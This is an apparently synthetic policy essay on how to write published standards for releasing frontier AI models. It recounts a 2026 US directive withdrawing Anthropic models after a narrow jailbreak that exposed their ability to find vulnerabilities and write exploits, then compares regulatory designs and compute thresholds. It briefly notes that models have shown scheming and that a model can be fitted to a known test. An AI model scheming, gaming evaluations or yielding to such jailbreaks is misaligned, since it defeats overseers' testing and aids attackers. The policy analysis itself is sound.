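# Clear, objective standards for developing and releasing frontier AI

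## How AI releases came to be decided case by case in 2026

Standards for frontier AI are requirements, published in advance by a public authority or an industry body, that a company must meet before developing or releasing one of the most capable AI models of its time. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such requirements for decades. The US federal government has published none for AI models, yet in the summer of 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a family of models. Libertarians, civil-liberties groups and members of Congress from both parties then asked for rules that companies can read beforehand. What should those rules contain, how exact can they be, and who should apply them?

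A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Release* means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to selected partners, to paying users, or to anyone as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Safeguards* are measures that make a model harder to misuse, such as a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones). A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for a few requests, and a universal one works for nearly all. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. An *ad hoc decision* is one that officials make about a single model or company without having published any criteria.

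### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the order was motivated partly by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That skill can help a hospital patch its systems, but it can also help a criminal shut them down.

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of government networks, but Section 3 deals with the release of models. In that section, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things, one of which is a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence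 agency, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release, which happens later. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access, and the order doesn't require officials to reach a view by any date or say what happens if they don't.

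Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But agencies keep whatever powers other laws already give them, as section 5(a) makes explicit. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right that they could enforce against the government in court.

The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

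### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), Anthropic itself said it had the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable.

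The trouble began on Thursday evening, after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. The White House asked the NSA to help review the matter. The NSA replied that Fable's guardrails could be stripped away, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

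According to Axios' Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses under export-control law to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of the power novel in several ways. An Anthropic customer soon asked a court to set the directive aside.

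The directive still allowed Americans to use Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The model was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic said the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

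That night, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also seen a report that it took to be the basis of the directive. It later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Both assessments are tied to Anthropic, which ran the comparison and had shared the report with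 Moussouris.

Administration officials said Anthropic would not cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. Other officials said they had spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to act, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Officials also thought the bypass was much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the technique opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Several sources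 also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organization abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked that access without needing the threat. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* linked the June directive to similar fears about Chinese access, though how the White House had learned of the access remained unclear. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

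In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler replied that the department assesses models at CAISI. He added that an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not need sign-off from other departments.

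A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. No public record of the calls shows which account is right, but the two may differ less than they appear to. Amodei reportedly argued on those calls that the bypass was narrow, and an official who had just asked for the model to be taken down could well have heard that as a refusal.

Part of the dispute is factual, and a good test could resolve it by measuring how much the technique unlocked that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But the parties also disagreed about what should follow from the answer. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. One administration official took the warning as an admission that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed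 the model anyway. There was no published release criterion that either side could cite.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its foreign staff and to the organizations on a list attached to a second letter. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

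In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June. The directive may still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have a weakness worth fixing, but an outsider cannot tell what condition Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. Lutnick's announcement, as reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentioned only weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

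### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The day after the shutdown, an administration official gave Axios a rough rule that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, later asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo described by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

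Whether GPT-5.6 was at the level of Mythos depends on the test. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench. However, when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. It still accepted the limited preview as a short-term step, but objected to making this the long-term default and asked for a "repeatable process".

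On 7 July, after more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced that the public would get the model two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected the term: "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June order and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. But Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 a week earlier, and Kessler said in July testimony reported by S&P Global that any company tempted to skip the order's voluntary pathway now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. The review is legally voluntary, but a company that saw Fable 5 taken offline on a Friday night will probably not treat it as voluntary.

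The framework that the order called for might have cleared this up, but the administration had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration finished the framework on 1 August and showed it on 4 August to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The details known so far come from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and its sources said that "state of the art" has no clear definition. Models with downloadable weights are exempt for now, though officials told the companies they were considering an extension, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it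 unclear who could be a trusted partner, and whether a foreign government could.

The White House kept its voluntary framework for testing AI models private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that firms outside the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law. In September more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to release the document, arguing in Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. At the end of September six companies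 signed a Joint Commitment with the White House on audits and internal controls. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models it covers.

### What a developer could have known on 11 June

On 11 June, the day before the letter, a company planning a release could learn from the executive order that the government cared most about cyber capability, that the NSA director would set the threshold, and that officials had until August to design a voluntary review. It could also find three advisory opinions on the export bureau's website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that supported the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Anthropic knew somewhat more, because it had already been threatened with export controls once.

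No amount of reading would have told the company:

- whether its model was a covered frontier model, since the threshold did not yet exist and the tests behind it would be classified;
- whether a single narrow jailbreak was enough to take a model off the market;
- whether officials would look at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that of the models and tools already available, or only at what the model could do;
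- that the Commerce Department would treat a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export;
- that the decision would come from the Commerce Secretary, who has only a consulting role in section 3 of the order;
- how much time it would have to respond, or what would bring the model back.

Past reviews were also becoming less useful as a guide. Around 9 June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized.

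### The questions a rulebook must answer

Deciding case by case lets officials respond to dangers that rules did not anticipate. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and nobody writing rules in May could have described the technique that Amazon found in June. Officials who believed the danger was real had a power that took effect within hours. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the government could keep an emergency power and still publish criteria for ordinary releases. Mayer Brown noted that under existing law, once the export bureau knows which technical parameters worry it, it could publish them in a holding category of the control list, where every developer would see them.

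On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*. They asked for the evidence behind the directive, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. Their questions were about one directive. For a rulebook that has to work for every developer, they widen into five:

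1. Whom do the rules cover? The leaked definition leaves out models with downloadable weights, whatever those models can do.
2. Where does the line lie? A rulebook needs a level of dangerous ability at which further duties begin, and a condition that the model and its safeguards must satisfy before release. The second is the harder to write, because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is.
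3. Which test counts? GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a match for Mythos Preview on one benchmark and fell short of a complete attack on real browsers.
4. Who decides, and by when? This includes what happens if the date passes and the government has not made up its mind.
5. How do the rules change? Models improve within months, so any fixed threshold will need revising. Developers will want notice of the revision, which Lutnick's power to alter the Mythos list at any time did not give them.

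## Choosing how precise the rules are and how they can be changed

Each of the five questions can have a vague answer or an exact one. Congress could set a *broad principle*, such as forbidding developers to release a model that makes serious cyberattacks much easier, and leave officials to decide what "much easier" means for each model. Or an agency could set a *precise rule* by naming, before any developer submits a model, a test, a passing score and a number of hours of attempted jailbreaking.

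### When precision pays

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between a precise rule and a broad principle as a choice about when to research what conduct is safe. (Kaplow calls a broad principle a "standard", as lawyers often do, but the word has a wider meaning here.) With a precise rule, the government pays for the research once, before anyone acts. With a broad principle, every developer pays lawyers and testers to guess what officials will decide, and the officials still have to do the research when a case reaches them. A precise rule therefore costs more to write but less to apply, and which approach costs less overall depends on how often similar cases come up. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires.

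Let R be the cost of writing a precise rule and r the cost of applying it to one model, and let P and p be the same two costs for a broad principle. After n models the precise rule has cost R + nr and the broad principle P + np. The precise rule is cheaper once

n > (R − P) / (p − r).

From April to mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released about eleven frontier models, or roughly one every three weeks, counting releases to selected partners. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 (with its twin, Mythos 5), Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released four models within seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The total would be higher if it included Chinese models and lower if it included only record-breaking ones.

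As an invented example, suppose a precise rule on cyber misuse costs $20 million to write, most of it for building the test, and $0.5 million to apply to each model. A broad principle costs $1 million to write and $3 million to apply to each model, because experts spend weeks arguing over each release. The precise rule becomes cheaper overall at the eighth release, after less than six months at the 2026 pace. This leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as letting a dangerous model through or holding back a harmless one, which could easily exceed all the other costs.

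The argument weakens if the eighth model is so unlike the first that the rule no longer fits it. Suppose the test becomes outdated after four releases and the agency has to start again. The next four models then cost $22 million under the precise rule and $12 million under a principle already in place. But if the agency can replace just the test, for $5 million, the precise rule costs $7 million for those four models and is cheaper again. The cost of revising a rule therefore matters as much as its precision.

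Much of a release also repeats earlier ones. Each time, the developer has to know what to submit, to whom, how far in advance, and when an answer is due. An agency can set all of that precisely today, but it will find it much harder to specify which new abilities are intolerable. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, two things people often confuse. An agency can write a precise rule with different limits for a model sold to vetted hospitals and a model that anyone can download, so people who complain that rules are crude are often objecting to short rules.

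A broad principle becomes easier to apply if officials publish their decisions with reasons, because each decision then guides the next similar case. The Commerce Department gave no such guidance with Fable 5.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advised governments to begin with broad principles for most of frontier AI safety and move toward precise rules later. They said that in the meantime regulators and outside reviewers should closely monitor how developers carry out the principles, and governments should urgently build expertise. They assumed, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, regulators have limited expertise and developers can handle uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they wrote, a regime with more rules might be better. Some of the assumptions look weaker two years later, now that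 CAISI has tested several frontier models and companies have gone through several generations of classifiers. In 2026 the US government also adopted a vague approach without the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues had recommended alongside broad principles.

### Prescribing a method, a result or a plan

A lawmaker also has to choose what the requirement applies to. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe a method, meaning the equipment or steps a firm must use. It can prescribe a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the firm to write its own plan for reaching a public goal and then follow it, which they call management-based regulation.

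American meat inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is of little use against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat or poultry plant to write a plan listing the hazards at every stage of processing and the points at which it can remove or reduce them. For each point, the plant sets its own limit, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a reading goes over the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and all the records and take their own samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. US regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

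Coglianese and Lazer found that plans work best where firms differ and the regulator has trouble measuring results. The government can prescribe a method if firms are alike, or a result if it can measure one. Frontier AI is a mixed case because a tester can measure whether a model will write a working exploit, but nobody can count the cyberattacks that a safeguard prevented.

Here is the same concern, cyber misuse, drafted in each form. A covered model is one to which the rulebook applies. The method clause:

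> The developer of a covered model must screen every request with a classifier for exploit-writing, retrain the classifier within 14 days of any confirmed jailbreak, and check the identity of each customer for whom it switches the classifier off.

The result clause:

> A developer must not release a covered model if five security specialists, given a combined 200 working hours and with the safeguards on, can use it to write working attacks on fully updated versions of the listed browsers, but cannot do so in the same time with models already on the market.

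The plan clause:

> Before releasing a model, the developer must give the regulator a plan that lists the ways attackers could misuse the model. For each one, the plan must name a safeguard, set the measured level at which that safeguard counts as failed, and state what the developer will do if it fails and within how many hours. The developer must follow the plan, keep records showing that it did so, and correct the plan after every failure.

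Anthropic would probably have met the method clause on 12 June, since it had classifiers and would have had two weeks to retrain them. Under the result clause, a week of testing would have settled the factual part of the dispute, whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new, but not by Friday evening. Under the plan clause, Anthropic would have written down before launch how it would respond to a narrow jailbreak, and the calls that Friday would have been about whether it was following that plan, but Anthropic would have chosen its own limit.

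The leading developers already write plans of this kind voluntarily. Pistillo (2025) collected the complaints about them in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. The danger levels are loosely defined. Reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Anthropic had not yet defined its highest levels. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company has kept its commitments. Pistillo pointed to British government advice that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree. A lawmaker who chooses the plan clause should follow that advice and let the regulator set the limit for the few outcomes that nobody would leave to the company.

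### The case for leaving it to officials

Officials have good reasons to want discretion, including the need to respond to new developments. But a surprising technique, such as Amazon's, often leads to a harm that people expected. Everyone was already worried about models that help people write exploits, and the result clause would have covered such a model. Officials do need a reserve power for harms of a new kind.

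Speed is another reason, but Secretary Lutnick could act quickly on 12 June because he had the export-control power, and he could have used it just as fast to enforce a published criterion. Restoring Fable 5 took 18 days, and might have taken less time if Anthropic had known from the start what it had to fix.

The need for secrecy is the hardest of these arguments to answer. The government may know from intelligence sources which foreign group is trying to obtain a model, and attackers can use a published test to learn where to probe, while developers can train their models to pass it. Still, an agency can publish what it measures and the threshold it sets while keeping the test items secret. If even the threshold would reveal sensitive information, officials can show it to cleared staff at every affected developer on the same day.

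However, an official who doesn't have to give reasons can punish a critic or spare a friend. There is no public proof that politics decided the Fable 5 case, but without criteria the government cannot dispel the suspicion. Defenders of discretion reply that companies can slant written rules too, since the largest ones have the staff to sit on drafting committees. That is true, but rivals can read and challenge a slanted rule, which they can't do when an official favors a company in a private phone call.

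Industry's most common complaint is uncertainty. The usual answer, that a developer can ask the government through the voluntary process, is of little help to a start-up that has never seen the framework.

When officials don't give reasons for a decision, the next developer also learns nothing from it. Officials may learn from it privately, and CAISI's testers surely know more after GPT-5.6 than they did before, but CAISI loses that knowledge when they leave.

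### How precise rules fail

Precise rules go out of date. When OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. As Pistillo noted, OpenAI's later models showed dangerous abilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

Rules can also encourage box-ticking, as Schuett and colleagues warned. A developer could satisfy the method clause above with a classifier that is retrained on schedule but still performs poorly.

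The worst failure is designing to the test, and Volkswagen is the classic case. From about 2008, the company sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The limit was exact and the test procedure was public, and the cars passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

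The agency had a case even though the cars had passed, because US law backs up the numerical limit with a broad principle, a ban on "defeat devices", meaning parts or programs that weaken emissions controls in normal driving. An AI rulebook needs a similar ban. It also needs an equivalent of the road test, such as unannounced tests of the model that customers use, because a developer can fit a model to a known test without intending to cheat, just by training on similar problems.

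### Ways to keep the rules current

A legislature can set the goal in a statute and leave the numbers to an agency. In the Clean Air Act, Congress called for air-quality limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Environmental Protection Agency sets the limits and must review them every five years. For AI, Congress could name the harms and let an agency set each capability threshold, the measured level of dangerous ability at which further duties apply.

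American agencies usually change such numbers by notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments for a month or two, answers the important ones and publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so drafting and answering take much longer than the comment period, and a major rule commonly takes a year or more. An agency with good cause can move faster by issuing the rule first and taking comments afterwards, and Congress exempted export controls from the procedure almost entirely. If the Commerce Department had had a general criterion in June, it could have published it about as fast as it sent a letter.

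An agency can also adopt by reference a technical standard that an outside body maintains. Pistillo suggested this approach for dangerous abilities, with standards bodies agreeing on a list of the component skills that come before them and company safety policies adopting the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could prepare a first consensus. US federal agencies, however, must identify a specific edition by date in their rules, so adopting a new edition requires another rulemaking.

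Finally, a rule can have a review date or an expiry date. Agencies often miss review dates because missing them has few consequences. An expiry date is harder to ignore, but if the agency is late, there is no rule. It seems safer to let only the rule's number expire and keep its broad principle in force, so that a late agency has to go back to judging cases one by one. Developers in the middle of a review will want protection against the change, which nuclear licensing has long had to provide.

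### The EU's law and its missing technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These requirements include risk management and human oversight. The Act leaves the engineering detail to *harmonised standards* from outside bodies, and those standards came late.

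According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. Their joint committee, which includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, drafts it while Commission staff observe. The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. The standard is a means of compliance, a method the regulator has accepted in advance as proof that a company meets a requirement.

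The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, under which a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). But CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gave April 2027 as the date for several of them. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act in the meantime, and the Commission began drafting guidelines as a fallback.

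Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards. For example, according to the European Commission, an international standard for managing AI already existed, but its goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so the committee had to write a new one.

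That new standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It describes how a company should set up and maintain a management system, so it is closest to the plan clause. A week after that citation, the other standards were still in development.

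By then the EU had changed the law to accommodate the late standards. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, named the delay as one reason the burden on companies was heavier than expected. It moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought Brussels had only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems. If so, publishing the standards on time would not have solved the problem, though companies would at least have known what they had to do.

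Frontier models come under a different chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them, European Parliament Research reported. It refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted in about nine months and which lets each company define the risk it will accept. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, and it has worked fairly well as a stopgap because it has given developers guidance since the summer of 2025. But developers who follow it get no presumption of conformity, so they still lack the legal certainty that harmonised standards were meant to bring.

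In the EU, as in Washington, drafting by outside bodies has also raised a complaint about transparency. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How fast revision has to be

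The table compares the time each route takes with the 2026 pace of one frontier release every three weeks. The three months for an annex is an assumption that allows one month to draft, one for comments and one to decide.

| Route | Time | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control or other emergency rule | days to weeks | none or one |
| New number in a technical annex, under a short fixed procedure | about 3 months | 4 |
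| Amendment of the EU's AI Act (the Digital Omnibus) | about 8 months | 11 |
| EU Code of Practice, first version | about 9 months | 13 |
| Ordinary US notice and comment | a year or more | 17 or more |
| First harmonised standard under the AI Act, from request to citation | 3 years and 5 months | about 60 |

The EU amended its law much faster than its standards bodies wrote the first standard. A single developer releases models less often than the whole field does, but still too often for the slower routes to keep up. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and only two routes in the table, the annex and the emergency rule, fit within those five months.

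The parts of a rulebook that go out of date fastest, such as the names of tests, the scores and the list of browsers in the result clause, should therefore go in an annex that an agency can change within three months. The rules on who must submit a model, how long the review may take and what reasons the developer gets will hardly need to change, so they can go through the slow procedure once. The EU's experience also suggests that a duty that depends on a technical standard should begin a fixed number of months after the standard appears, with an interim method from the agency in case the committee is late. The Commission proposed something similar for the high-risk rules in November 2025, with final dates as a backstop, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

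## Deciding which developers, models and stages are covered

A company needs to know whether a rulebook applies to it before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Every year, the state's Department of Technology must reconsider whom the law covers. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), lists what the department must weigh: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

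Lawmakers can decide what to cover based on the computation used to develop a model, the size of the company, the model's measured abilities, or an official's decision to designate it. Company size meets the criteria on California's checklist best, but it is the weakest indicator of danger.

### Counting training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb:

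C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule works for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so counting all of them overestimates the number of operations.

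Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- 100 billion parameters: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

| Regime | Computation | Company | 9 × 10²⁴ model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | over 10²³ | any | covered | covered |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | over 10²⁵, or designation | any | only if designated | covered |
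| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | over 10²⁵ | over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | not covered | covered if the company is big enough |
| California SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million in yearly revenue for the fuller duties | not covered | not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ | same as California | not covered | not covered |
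| Illinois SB 315 | over 10²⁶ | same as California | not covered | not covered |

The larger model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American states' threshold. The EU's basic duties are documentation and a copyright policy, while its "systemic risk" duties include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and protecting it from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

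The figures for New York come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and those for Illinois come from a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describe the version the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states have two tiers. Any developer above 10²⁶ must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, and a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028.

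The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June defines a covered developer but not a covered model. If a company trains both models in the example, the larger one makes it a covered developer, but it is unclear whether the framework also covers the smaller one.

The smaller model is also closer to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold than it looks. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in a developer's estimate, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could be 1.17 × 10²⁵. The Commission also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other refinement after the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that this later work took 10 to 20% of a model's total compute. If the 9 × 10²⁴ covers only the main run and the later work takes 15% of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the heavier duties apply.

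The trigger's main attraction is that a developer can do this arithmetic before training. Outsiders mostly can't, because leading companies rarely publish parameter and token counts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed the White House, was not one of the three. It may have used less computation than they did, or outsiders may have had too little information to estimate how much it used.

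### How small models slip under the line

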